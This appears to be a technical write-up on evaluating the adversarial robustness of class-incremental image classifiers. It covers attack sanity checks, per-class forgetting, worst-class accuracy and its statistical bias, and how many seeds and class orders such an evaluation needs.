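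Some of the attack results in *SHIELD* would fail the sanity checks if the budgets were equal. On Permuted MNIST, the version with blending has a standard accuracy of 97.96%. Its accuracy is 97.44% under PGD, but only 79.09% under single-step FGSM and 80.08% under AutoAttack, so PGD evidently missed almost all of the existing errors. On Split-CIFAR-100, accuracy is 46.48% under FGSM, far lower than under AutoAttack. *SHIELD* attributes the low FGSM results to a mismatch between the attack budget and the training budget, and in its TinyImageNet experiment FGSM had twice the budget of the other attacks. Unequal budgets probably also explain why its smaller Split-CIFAR-100 model did worse under FGSM than under AutoAttack.

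*SHIELD* also notes that its standard accuracies for EWC and GPM on Split-CIFAR-100 differ from those of Ru and colleagues because it swaps the FGSM and standard columns of their table, assuming the original order was a mistake. The assumption is reasonable, but Ru and colleagues would have to confirm it.

*SHIELD* also includes a theorem about when a certificate survives updates in later stages. Let M be the gap between the lowest possible score of the true class and the highest possible score of any other class. According to the theorem, the certificate survives an update if no score for the image changes by more than M/2, because the true class can then lose at most M/2 and any other class can gain at most M/2.

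The theorem's condition covers only the change at the unaltered image, but a certificate has to hold for every image within the budget. Suppose that the "cat" score is 1 + w(x − x₀), the "dog" score is always 0, the unaltered input is x₀ and the budget is 0.1. With w = 1, the "cat" score stays between 0.9 and 1.1, so M is 0.9. If later training raises w to 20, the score at x₀ is still exactly 1 and the theorem's condition holds. But the "cat" score can now drop to −1, below the "dog" score, so the certificate no longer holds. The flatness term of Cho and colleagues is meant to prevent this kind of loss.

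The condition held for 99.00% of the certified images on Split-CIFAR-100 and 97.70% on Permuted MNIST, but these figures do not show that the certificates remained valid. A tester needs to recompute the bounds for the test images from every earlier stage after each update.

In the class-incremental setting, the certificate also does not cover how the model chooses between networks. The model runs the image through the networks for all stages and uses the most confident answer. A certificate for the right network does not stop an attacker from making a wrong one more confident. The 15.17% figure therefore depends on how well the attack targeted this selection step, and an adaptive attack designed for it could lower the figure further.

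## What does an average hide about individual classes?

An average hides the most when a model has completely forgotten some classes. R-LwF-MC is a clear example in Cho and colleagues' results for Split-CIFAR-10 without a rehearsal buffer. It is an adversarially trained relative of LwF that restricts the loss for new images as FLAIR does.

| Method | Standard accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
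|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 18.98 | 16.30 | 16.27 |
| R-LwF-MC | 40.24 | 15.85 | 14.77 |
| FLAIR | 43.64 | 18.42 | 17.02 |

Cho and colleagues observe that most of the methods they compared lose all accuracy on the first stage once they learn another, and do well only on the latest stage. If plain adversarial training behaves this way here, the final model recognizes only two classes, much like Mi and colleagues' network with no countermeasure. Its accuracy on those classes, ships and trucks, would be five times the average, about 95% on unaltered images and 81.5% under PGD, and its accuracy on the other eight would be about zero.

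This is an inference, because the curves behind the observation come from Split-CIFAR-100, but the R-BWT of −72.36 fits it well. If robust accuracy on every earlier stage ended at zero, it must have averaged 72.36% when the model had just learned those stages. That is close to the 74.63% that the jointly trained model of Mi and colleagues reached when choosing between the two classes of a stage.

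R-LwF-MC has a standard accuracy of 40.24%. Four perfectly classified classes out of ten would give only 40%, so it must correctly classify some images from at least five. Yet its average under PGD is slightly lower than that of a model that has probably forgotten eight of the ten classes. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers that Cho and colleagues also split into five stages, R-LwF-MC has a standard accuracy of 58.02%, compared with 19.10% for plain adversarial training. Under PGD, R-LwF-MC scores 5.01% and plain adversarial training scores 10.72%.

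The averages do not show how R-LwF-MC's robust accuracy is distributed across classes. It could all come from two classes, or it could be spread thinly over ten. Under AutoAttack, FLAIR's average is only 0.75 points higher than that of plain adversarial training, but a user with photographs of all ten classes would find the two models very different. An average close to 100/T percent, where T is the number of stages (20% for five stages), is a good reason to look at the classes separately. Even with 2,000 stored images, adversarially trained DER reached only 24.30% standard and 16.21% PGD accuracy.

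### Uneven forgetting with equal rehearsal

Rehearsal usually keeps a model from forgetting old classes completely, but the model still forgets some classes more than others. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, measured this on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They stored the same share of images from every old class, so differences in forgetting could not come from differences in rehearsal. They varied the class order, the number of classes per stage and the share of images stored (8, 20 or 40%), and sampled 1,200 second and third stages from the possible combinations. Even the smallest buffer held 40 images per CIFAR-100 class.

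They define the forgetting of class c as the share of its original accuracy that the model has lost:

F_c = (accuracy when learned − accuracy now) / accuracy when learned

A class whose accuracy drops from 80% to 20% has a forgetting of 0.75, and one whose accuracy drops from 80% to 68% has a forgetting of 0.15. If these are the most and least forgotten classes, the forgetting range is 0.60. The half-gap is the average forgetting of the more forgotten half of the old classes minus that of the less forgotten half. The table gives the means for stages that add 10% or 20% of the dataset's classes.

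| Stage | Range, CIFAR-100 | Half-gap, CIFAR-100 | Range, Tiny-ImageNet | Half-gap, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.27 |

In 12% of the sampled stages, the least forgotten class even did slightly better than when the model first learned it.

The range may grow from stage to stage simply because there are more classes to compare, although Tamajo and colleagues read the growth as a sign that the imbalance gets worse. The third stage has twice as many old classes as the second, and the gap between the highest and lowest values tends to widen as the number of values grows. For normally distributed values with a constant spread, doubling the number of classes from 10, 20 or 40 widens the expected range by 12 to 21%. The observed increases were about 13% on CIFAR-100 and 8% on Tiny-ImageNet, and the half-gap, which depends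 much less on the number of classes, hardly changed. The imbalance itself is too large to be an artefact of small test sets. For a CIFAR-100 class whose accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, sampling error in the forgetting measure is about 0.07, while a half-gap of 0.25 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16 across classes.

To explain why some classes suffer more, Tamajo and colleagues start from the gradient g_c of the loss over all the original training images of class c. Following this gradient would preserve the class. For any other vector v that contributes to an update, they measure its interference with the class as

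I_c(v) = −(v · g_c) / ‖g_c‖

which is positive when v works against the class. They add this up over training for three choices of v, using only the last layer's weights to save computation. For the self-induced coefficient, v is the gradient on the stored images of class c minus g_c, so the coefficient is high when a few stored images are a poor substitute for the full set. The cross-class coefficient uses the same difference for all the other old classes. For the new-dataset coefficient, v is the gradient from the new classes, restricted to the weights that compute the score of class c.

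The table shows how well each coefficient ranks the old classes by their eventual forgetting, as mean Spearman correlations.

| Predictor | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Self-induced | 0.86–0.88 | 0.56–0.68 |
| New-dataset | 0.65–0.75 | 0.46–0.53 |
| Cross-class | 0.19–0.20 | 0.36–0.40 |
| Linear model of all three | 0.88–0.91 | 0.72–0.77 |

The new classes also seem to influence the self-induced coefficient. When Tamajo and colleagues repeated a stage with different new classes but the same buffer, seed and starting weights, an old class tended to have more self-induced interference in the runs where the new classes interfered with it more. This makes the problem hard to prevent by storing more images of the classes that will be most affected, because which classes those are depends partly on classes that have not arrived yet.

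These results all measure standard accuracy. Attacks could well make the imbalance worse, because attacked images of new classes affect the scores of old classes most when the classes look alike. In the running example, attacked dogs in stage 3 would probably harm cats more than airplanes. Tamajo and colleagues did not test this. The appendix to *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) does break attacks down by class, plotting success rates across stages for ten target classes per dataset and nine incremental methods. Those curves show how easily an attacker can make a model answer "rabbit" or "bicycle" as it learns more classes, but they don't measure how much robustness the rabbit class itself has lost.

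A tester can measure the loss directly by recording each class's robust accuracy when the model learns it and again at the end. Reporting the difference in points is safer than dividing it by the first value, as F_c does. If a class starts at 4% robust accuracy and ends at 2%, its forgetting is 0.5, but on CIFAR-100 that is a difference of two test images.

### Classes that are weak without incremental training

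Large differences between classes also occur in jointly trained models, so a weak class in an incremental model has not necessarily been forgotten. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found such differences on datasets with the same number of training images per class. On CIFAR-10, cats were by far the easiest class to attack. Adversarial training tended to widen the gaps between classes that ordinary training already produced.

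The same classes were weak in very different networks. Benz and colleagues compared class accuracies across architectures and found cosine similarities above 0.93 on CIFAR-10. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay made almost no difference. They concluded that the data is the main cause and suggested that accuracy is low for cats and dogs because they look alike.

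Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and measured an average accuracy of 46% under 20-step PGD, but 23% for the worst class. The table adds results from Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, who also used 20-step PGD, and from Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, who used AutoAttack. All of these results use a perturbation budget of 8/255.

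| Dataset and source | Standard, average (%) | Standard, worst class (%) | Robust, average (%) | Robust, worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Pethick and colleagues | 82.4 | 63.3 | 51.4 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-100, Pethick and colleagues | 56.3 | 6.0 | 28.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Jin and colleagues | 89.0 | 75.4 | 63.3 | 35.1 |
| CIFAR-100, Jin and colleagues | 54.6 | 19.0 | 22.8 | 1.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Jin and colleagues | 65.2 | 26.0 | 31.3 | 0.0 |

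The third row describes a very large network whose developers added a million generated images to the training data. It is much more robust on average than the ResNet-18 in the first row, even under a stronger attack, but its worst class is still 28 points below its average.

Weak attacks can overstate robustness, particularly for the worst class. When Pethick and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 model with AutoAttack instead of PGD, accuracy on its worst class dropped from 23.5% to 12.6%. Testing with PGD alone may therefore miss much of a model's weakness on that class.

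The most recent comparison, *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026), scores 17 published CIFAR-10 models without attacking them. An image's score is the probability the model gives the true class minus the probability it gives the most likely wrong class, multiplied by a constant, or zero if the model is wrong. The score is meant as a lower bound on the change an attacker would need to make to the image, measured as a Euclidean distance. Averaged by class, the scores were lowest for cats in 13 models and for dogs in the other four.

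Their table of scores contains a warning for anyone who tests on Split-CIFAR-10. In all 17 models, the four lowest classes are birds, cats, deer and dogs, which are exactly the classes of stages 2 and 3 when classes arrive in label order. For the model with the highest published robust accuracy, averaging the scores by stage gives:

| Stage | Classes | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Airplane, automobile | 0.57 |
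| 2 | Bird, cat | 0.33 |
| 3 | Deer, dog | 0.35 |
| 4 | Frog, horse | 0.50 |
| 5 | Ship, truck | 0.57 |

This model did not learn in stages, so the profile comes entirely from the difficulty of the classes. Someone who saw the same profile in an incremental model might conclude that it had forgotten the middle stages and kept the first.

Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models are less equally robust across classes. These models do have a larger difference between their highest and lowest class scores, but much of this is because their scores are higher overall. The model with the smallest difference, 0.111, has an average score of only 0.105, which leaves little room for its classes to differ. The pattern reverses with the Gini coefficient, which divides the differences between classes by the average score. The five models with the highest average scores have the five lowest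 Gini coefficients. The same problem affects comparisons between a weak incremental model and a strong joint one, because a model with almost no robustness has small gaps between its classes.

### What to compute

The basic class measures require no additional attacks. If the tester saves the result for each image instead of just a single total, they can calculate robust accuracy for each class and for the classes added at each stage.

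The tester can separate forgetting from the difficulty of a class by comparing these figures with those of a jointly trained model that has the same architecture and defence. The robust accuracies below are invented.

| Stage | Classes | Joint model (%) | Incremental model (%) | Stage average, joint | Stage average, incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Airplane, automobile | 60, 70 | 18, 22 | 65.0 | 20.0 |
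| 2 | Bird, cat | 35, 22 | 16, 8 | 28.5 | 12.0 |
| 3 | Deer, dog | 38, 40 | 18, 16 | 39.0 | 17.0 |
| 4 | Frog, horse | 55, 60 | 30, 34 | 57.5 | 32.0 |
| 5 | Ship, truck | 65, 66 | 70, 68 | 65.5 | 69.0 |

The incremental model is least robust on stage 2, but incremental training reduced robustness most on stage 1, where the model is 45 points below the joint model, compared with 16.5 on stage 2. The average of 30% hides both of these facts, as well as the fact that ships and trucks alone contribute almost half of the total.

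Pethick and colleagues describe worst-class robust accuracy, 8% here, as the accuracy against an attacker who chooses the class as well as the change to the image. Such an attacker is realistic for a filter that blocks several kinds of prohibited image, if a user can get what they want by submitting whichever kind the filter handles worst. If the attacker cannot choose the class, the classes that matter most are those where an error does the most harm. Benz and colleagues give the example of the class "human" in autonomous driving.

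Accuracy on the worst class is less useful for comparing models on datasets with many classes, because most models score near zero on at least one class. Pethick and colleagues therefore also report the mean accuracy over the worst fifth of classes, which is two classes on CIFAR-10 and twenty on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, their standard adversarial training scored 6.5% on this measure and 0% on the worst class. Their own method, which trains more often on the classes with the highest loss, raised these figures to 7.7% and 4%, while average accuracy fell from 28.2% to 25.2%.

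For incremental models, even accuracy on the worst fifth of classes can be zero. With ten classes, it would be zero both for a model that has forgotten two classes and for one that has forgotten eight. Reporting how many classes fall below a fixed level, such as 5%, would distinguish the two models, as would listing the accuracy of every class. The full list also shows whether the classes fall into separate groups. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) notes that the distribution of class-wise robust accuracy under adversarial training often has two peaks, and leaves the cause to future work.

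Jin and colleagues use a robust confusion matrix to show which classes the errors go to, which the list does not show. Its entry c(i,j) is the share of attacked images of class j that the model assigns to class i, with zeros on the diagonal. Each column sum is the robust error of one class, and the largest is the error of the worst class. The row sums matter more for incremental models because they show which classes the model wrongly predicts most often. In Split-CIFAR-10, the last stage contains ships and trucks, which are two of the nine possible wrong answers for any old class, so they would receive 22% of the errors on old classes if those errors were spread evenly. A much higher share would suggest that the attacks exploit a general preference for recent classes. If most misclassified cats are labeled as dogs, similarity between the two classes is the more likely cause.

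The matrix depends on the attack. If an attack stops at its first success, the matrix records only the first wrong class it reaches, and with a combination such as AutoAttack, that class comes from whichever component succeeded first. Using one attack with a fixed number of steps gives more consistent results. A targeted attack towards each wrong class in turn is more thorough, but takes nine times as much computation on CIFAR-10.

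It is tempting to fold the average and the worst class into a single score. Li and Liu propose the relative gain in worst-class accuracy minus the relative loss in average accuracy:

ρ = (W′ − W)/W − (A − A′)/A

where W and A are the worst-class and average robust accuracy before a change to the training method, and W′ and A′ are the values after it. The formula is undefined if the original worst class is at zero, as it often is after forgetting. Just above zero it is extremely unstable. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues on CIFAR-100, Li and Liu's method changed the worst class of TRADES from 1% to 3% and the average from 23.57% to 22.89%. That gives ρ = 2.00 − 0.03 = 1.97, a spectacular score that comes down to two test images.

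### Sampling error in a single class

If a class has n test images and a true robust accuracy of p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a true accuracy of 20%, this gives:

| Figure | Test images | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One Tiny-ImageNet class | 50 | 5.7 |
| One CIFAR-100 class | 100 | 4.0 |
| One CIFAR-10 class | 1,000 | 1.3 |
| One stage of Split-CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 1.3 |
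| One stage of Split-CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 0.9 |
| The whole CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 test set | 10,000 | 0.4 |

A CIFAR-100 class with 20 correct answers out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 29%. A class can also have some robustness and still get no correct answers. This has a 5% chance of happening in 100 images if the class's true accuracy is almost 3%, and in 50 images if it is almost 6%. On Split-CIFAR-100, averages over the classes introduced at the same stage are about three times as precise as results for single classes, so they are a better basis for claims about forgetting.

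These errors leave out the variation between training runs, which can be much larger for the worst class than for the average. In three runs of Pethick and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 5.2 points for the worst class and 0.1 for the average.

Checking many classes at once requires wider margins of error. Shah and colleagues derive one from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded quantity. With ten classes of 1,000 images each, there is a 95% probability that all ten class scores are within 0.069 of their true values, and that the measured difference between the highest and lowest is within 0.137 of the true difference. In three of their 17 CIFAR-10 models, the measured difference is smaller than 0.137, so the bound does not rule out that all the classes are equally robust. For accuracy, the same inequality gives a margin of 5.5 percentage points for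 the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 20 points for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. These margins are conservative, but they show that a table of a hundred class accuracies can establish little about any single class.

### The lowest of many noisy figures

The worst class has a further problem, because the tester selects it for having the lowest measured accuracy, and bad luck is one way to end up with the lowest. Let r_c be the true robust accuracy of class c, r̂_c the measured one, and w the class that is truly worst. The lowest measured value can never exceed r̂_w, since r̂_w is one of the values that the tester compares. On average r̂_w equals r_w, so

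E[min r̂_c] ≤ r_w

and the lowest measured accuracy is on average too low, or at best correct.

The bias can be large. If all hundred classes of CIFAR-100 had a true robust accuracy of exactly 20%, the lowest measured figure would average 10.6%, showing a gap of more than nine points where none exists. The mean of the worst fifth would be about 14.4%, so it is also biased, but less. With CIFAR-10's ten classes of 1,000 images each, again all at 20%, the lowest figure would average about 18%.

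Splitting the test set removes the bias from selecting a class that scored low partly by chance. The tester divides each class's images into two halves, finds the class with the lowest accuracy on the first half, and reports that class's accuracy on the second. Chance errors in the first half don't affect the second, so the result is an unbiased estimate for the selected class. If another class is actually worse, the result overestimates the minimum accuracy. The next table compares the two approaches for 100 classes with 100 test images each.

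| True accuracies | True worst class (%) | Lowest figure on the whole test set, on average (%) | Figure from the split, on average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes at 20% | 20 | 10.6 | 20 |
| One class at 5%, the rest at 20% | 5 | 5.0 | 9 |

In the second case, the first half has only 50 images per class, so the tester identifies the weak class a little over 70% of the time and otherwise reports a class whose true accuracy is 20%. The simple minimum works well here because the weak class is so far below the others that another class rarely scores lower by chance.

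The simple minimum is too low on average and the split figure is too high, so reporting both roughly brackets the true value. Swapping the two halves and averaging the two results makes the split figure less noisy. The training set is a poor substitute for the first half, because Jin and colleagues found that the worst class under attack can differ between training and test images.

The published gaps between average and worst-class accuracy are mostly too large to be explained by selecting the lowest of many noisy scores. Jin and colleagues measured an average of 22.8% on CIFAR-100. If all hundred classes were equally accurate, chance would put the lowest at around 13%, but they found 1%. The improvements from their method are small enough that chance could explain them. It raised the worst class from 1% to 4% on CIFAR-100, a difference of three test images, and from 0% to 4% on Tiny-ImageNet,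 a difference of two.

A tester who already suspects that a particular class is the weakest can avoid the selection problem by naming it before looking at the results. On CIFAR-10, cats are an obvious choice because they often come last in jointly trained models. All 1,000 cat test images can then go into a single unbiased estimate.

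## How many seeds and class orders are enough?

If a developer trains the same incremental model twice, the two copies usually differ in robust accuracy, even when tested on the same images with the same attack. A tester has to know how large these differences are before concluding that one method is better than another. The differences have four main sources.

| Source | What differs between runs | How to vary it alone |
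|---|---|---|
| Training noise | Initial weights, order of the batches, random cropping and flipping | Change the training seed |
| Buffer contents | Which old images the model can replay | Redraw the stored images |
| Class order | Which classes arrive together, and when | Shuffle the classes |
| Attack | Random starting points of PGD, random squares in Square Attack | Attack the same saved model again |

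### What a seed changes

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and the code determines which of these sources it affects. Mi and colleagues ran Split-CIFAR-10 with three seeds but always trained on the stages in the same order. ER picks its stored images at random, so their seeds probably changed everything in the table except the class order.

Some researchers shuffle the classes once and then keep that order. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes shuffling with seed 1993 as the common setting and traces it to the iCaRL paper. In other work, changing the seed also changes the class order. *The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual protocol as three fixed seeds that generate three class orders, and uses 0, 42 and 1993. A result "over three seeds" may therefore include the effect of class order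 or leave it out.

Fixed class orders make papers easier to compare. But if the order from seed 1993 favors one type of method, it will do so in every paper that uses it, and averaging over those papers won't remove the error.

A tester should average the results of several training runs, but combine the results of an attack's random starts image by image, as they would for different attacks.

### What three runs can establish

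For ER with plain adversarial training and 200 stored images, Mi and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 17.86 ± 0.29 under PGD. If 0.29 is the sample standard deviation s of n = 3 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is

mean ± t · s/√n

where t comes from Student's t distribution. For three runs t is 4.30, much more than the familiar 1.96 for large samples, because three results say little about the true spread. The half-width is 4.30 × 0.29/√3 = 0.72 points. Mi and colleagues' additions to the training method raised robust accuracy to 18.40%, a gain of only 0.54.

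The comparison should also include the uncertainty of the second figure, which has a standard deviation of 0.56. The standard error of the difference is √(0.29²/3 + 0.56²/3) = 0.36. Welch's test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads, has a critical value of t = 3.18 here and gives an interval from −0.6 to 1.7 points. The additions may therefore have had no effect or helped three times as much as reported.

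The same calculation for other class-incremental results on Split-CIFAR-10 gives:

| Training method with ER | Buffer | Attack | Without the additions | With the additions | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 200 | PGD | 17.86 ± 0.29 | 18.40 ± 0.56 | −0.6 to 1.7 |
| Plain adversarial training | 200 | AutoAttack | 16.94 ± 0.38 | 18.16 ± 0.50 | 0.2 to 2.3 |
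| Plain adversarial training | 5,120 | PGD | 27.28 ± 0.56 | 31.31 ± 0.07 | 2.7 to 5.4 |
| TRADES | 200 | PGD | 15.72 ± 0.82 | 19.85 ± 1.55 | 0.9 to 7.3 |
| TRADES | 5,120 | PGD | 16.30 ± 0.44 | 23.07 ± 6.10 | −8.3 to 21.8 |

The largest gain, 6.77 points, is the least certain because the three runs behind it varied so much. Mi and colleagues used only two seeds on Split-Tiny-ImageNet, which raises the critical t value to 12.7. ER with TRADES and the small buffer scored 2.04 ± 0.35 there, so its confidence interval extends 3.1 points in each direction, more than the score itself.

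Three seeds are plenty for the main finding. Mi and colleagues' jointly trained model had a robust accuracy of 50.93 ± 1.28, so its lead over ER with the small buffer is 33 points, give or take about 3.

### What does the number after ± mean?

These intervals assume that the number after ± is a sample standard deviation. In their supplement, Mi and colleagues call it a "standard deviation" in one place and a "standard error" in another. If the figures are standard errors, only the third row of the table still shows a clear gain. Some software also computes standard deviations by dividing by n instead of n − 1, as Lai and colleagues do in their formula for the usual protocol. With three runs, this makes the result 18% too small. Correcting this would widen the AutoAttack interval just enough to include zero.

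The supplement's row for X-DER with adversarial training and the small buffer seems to contain variances, which are squared standard deviations. It gives a robust forgetting of 27.84 ± 17.33, while the 2023 preprint gives 27.84 ± 4.16. All eight ± figures in the row are the squares of those in the preprint, apart from rounding.

The same table in the supplement lists ER with plain adversarial training and the additions at 18.20 ± 0.02% accuracy under attack and 47.70% on unaltered images. The main results list a method with the same name and buffer size at 18.40 ± 0.56% and 35.68%. Standard accuracy varies by only about 0.6 points between seeds, which can't explain a 12-point difference, so the two rows probably describe different versions of the method.

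Even a correctly labeled standard deviation is very imprecise after three runs. For normally distributed results, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it. A small standard deviation such as 0.07 may only mean that the three runs happened to give similar results.

### Paired runs

In a paired comparison, the tester trains both methods with the same seed, initial weights and class order, and subtracts one result from the other within each pair. The figures below are invented.

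| Pair | Method A (%) | Method B (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 18.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 17.9 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 18.2 | 18.7 | 0.5 |

Treated as six separate runs, they give a gain of 0.53 points with an interval from −0.3 to 1.3. The paired interval uses only the three differences and runs from 0.4 to 0.7, because conditions that helped A also helped B. The variance of the differences is

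s_D² = s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ · s_A · s_B

where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' results. Pairing has a price, since three differences leave less information for estimating the spread than six separate results, and t rises from 2.78 to 4.30. If the two methods vary equally, pairing three runs narrows the interval only when ρ is above about 0.6. With ten pairs, a correlation of 0.14 is enough.

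Giving two methods the same initial weights may not correlate their results much, because training soon moves the weights in different directions. Sharing a class order is more promising. In one of Lai and colleagues' experiments, all six methods did worse on an order designed to be hard than on one designed to be easy. The difference was 13.8 points for L2P, which trains small extra inputs for a frozen transformer, but only 0.7 for RanPAC, which fits a simple classifier to pre-trained features. Pairing therefore works best for similar methods, such as ER with and without an added component.

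### All 90 orders of six classes

To measure the effect of class order, Lai and colleagues used a problem small enough that they could try every order. They took six CIFAR-100 classes and split them into three stages of two. The order within a stage doesn't matter, so there are 6!/(2!)³ = 90 possible orders. They repeated the experiment with ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of everyday things.

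The table shows the lowest and highest standard accuracy, in percent, on the CIFAR-100 classes after the last stage. The middle column covers the class orders from seeds 0, 42 and 1993, and the last column covers three orders chosen by EDGE, Lai and colleagues' proposed protocol. MEMO, Zhou and colleagues' method, adds new deep layers at each stage. The last four methods start from pre-trained networks.

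| Method | All 90 orders | Three random orders | Three EDGE orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.50–39.00 | 26.17–27.50 | 12.50–28.17 |
| iCaRL | 36.33–53.33 | 43.00–43.00 | 38.50–43.33 |
| MEMO | 21.83–56.67 | 36.50–51.17 | 35.67–56.67 |
| L2P | 71.83–92.50 | 83.83–87.33 | 72.83–92.00 |
| CODA-Prompt | 64.67–87.00 | 76.83–81.83 | 73.00–84.17 |
| EASE | 95.33–95.83 | 95.50–95.50 | 95.33–95.67 |
| RanPAC | 98.50–98.83 | 98.67–98.83 | 98.67–98.83 |

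EWC's accuracy on its worst class order is less than half its lowest accuracy on the three random orders, even though those three results look stable. iCaRL's accuracy spans 17 points across the 90 orders, but it scored exactly 43.00% on all three random orders, so the standard deviation reported from those three would be zero.

Some of this spread is probably training noise, because each order has only one result. If noise alone had a standard deviation of 1 point, ninety results would span about 5 points. EWC's 12.50% is below the 16.7% expected from guessing among six classes. It implies an accuracy of at most 37.5% on the two newest classes, so that run may have failed to learn. Repeating the best and worst orders with new seeds would show how much of the difference is due to the order.

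Lai and colleagues describe the distribution of accuracies as close to normal, but they tested this after a Box–Cox transformation, which in effect raises every accuracy to the power that makes their distribution closest to normal. A power of 1 would mean no change was needed. The power for L2P on CIFAR-100 was 11.9, which indicates a long tail of class orders with low accuracy. Reporting only a mean and standard deviation would hide that tail and make such a method look safer than it is.

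### Building an easy and a hard order

EDGE finds extreme orders from class names, without training a model. It passes each name through CLIP's text encoder and measures how similar the resulting vectors are. It then scores an order by the similarity between consecutive stages:

S = K/((K − 1)N) · Σᵢ Σ Sim(c, c′), for c in stage i and c′ in stage i + 1

where K is the number of stages and N the number of classes.

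For the hard order, EDGE groups similar classes into the same stage and starts with the stage least similar to the rest. It then repeatedly adds the stage least similar to those already placed, tries several levels of grouping, and keeps the order with the lowest score. For the easy order, it spreads similar classes over different stages and looks for the highest score. On CIFAR-10, cats and dogs would tend to share a stage in the hard order and fall in neighboring stages in the easy one. The third order is random. Finding an order for 100 classes takes about half a second, so almost all the computing time goes to training.

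EDGE worked well for L2P on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Its hard order gave 58.5% accuracy and its easy order 72.3%. Of 600 random orders, only six did worse than the hard one, and none did better than the easy one. The order can also change which method ranks higher. On the same dataset, MOS beats RanPAC by 90.16% to 89.90% in the best EDGE result but loses by 87.69% to 89.31% in the worst.

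Similarity is still an imperfect guide. The paper's proof that the hard order has the largest error and the easy order the smallest relies on an error formula for a simplified model, and the measured correlation was positive for most but not all methods. CODA-Prompt's lowest EDGE result in the 90-order experiment was 8 points above its true minimum. Class names can also be uninformative. On a dataset of skin lesions, similarities from names had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with those from images. Replacing the names with short visual descriptions written by a language model raised the correlation to 0.65.

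### Does a mean need 20,000 orders?

Lai and colleagues also argue that random sampling can't give a reliable mean. According to their first theorem, the average over L random orders is within ε of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ if

L ≥ ln(2|Ω|/δ) / (2ε²)

where |Ω| is the number of possible orders. (This leaves out a correction that is negligible when L is small compared with |Ω|.) For 100 classes in ten stages, |Ω| is about 10⁹². They conclude that a tolerance of 0.1, or 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence takes about 20,000 orders.

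Their formula actually gives about 10,800 for that value of |Ω|. The higher figure comes from an approximation that also counts different orders within a stage. The more serious problem is that |Ω| does not belong in the formula. It is there because the proof uses a union bound, which divides the permitted 5% risk of error among all 10⁹² orders. That would make sense if the tester had to make a separate claim about each order, but there is only one mean to estimate. The ordinary Hoeffding bound is

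L ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = 3.69/0.02 ≈ 184.4

so 185 orders are enough, however many are possible. Opinion polls work for the same reason, since the sample a pollster needs hardly depends on the size of the country.

Even 185 is an overestimate, because Hoeffding's bound allows for accuracies anywhere from 0 to 100%. The standard deviation is a better guide. A span of 20 points over 90 orders corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points if the results are roughly normal. Three random orders would then give a half-width of about 10 points, ten orders 2.9 points and 64 orders 1 point.

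A second theorem is meant to show the benefit of including the best and worst class orders. Lai and colleagues calculate that about 50 random orders are enough if the accuracies of these two orders differ by 10 points. But in that case every order's accuracy is already within 10 points of the mean, so a single order meets the tolerance.

The proof also assumes that an average including the two extremes is centered on the true mean, which is correct only if they lie equally far above and below it. Suppose the true mean is 70%, the worst order gives 55% and the best gives 75%. With a typical order at 70%, the three average 66.7%, more than 3 points too low. Averaging random orders introduces no such bias, although any particular three may be far off. The standard deviation of three EDGE orders is also unsuitable for a confidence interval, because EDGE picks two of them for being far apart.

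Random sampling can also miss the worst class orders, as Lai and colleagues point out. The chance that three random orders all miss the worst tenth is 0.9³, or 73%. A tester needs 29 random orders for a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst tenth, and 299 for the worst hundredth. EDGE's hard order for L2P on CUB-200 was in about the worst hundredth, so EDGE can search for bad cases with very little compute.

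### Seeds and orders measured separately

In *PatchAdaNet*, Aouaidjia, Duan and colleagues (2026) varied the seed and the class order separately. Their method learns image features without labels and stores no old images. They trained a convolutional version and a transformer version with 15 seeds and a fixed class order, then with five class orders and a fixed seed. The table gives standard accuracy in the class-incremental setting, with the range in brackets.

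| Dataset and network | 15 seeds, one order | 5 orders, one seed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 65.9 ± 0.7 (64.8–67.0) | 67.1 ± 2.6 (62.9–69.7) |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 64.5 ± 0.4 (63.8–65.1) | 65.7 ± 2.4 (61.8–67.7) |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 22.3 ± 4.1 (17.9–28.5) | 30.5 ± 1.5 (28.8–31.9) |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | 32.0 ± 1.1 (29.3–32.9) | 35.4 ± 1.0 (33.9–36.6) |

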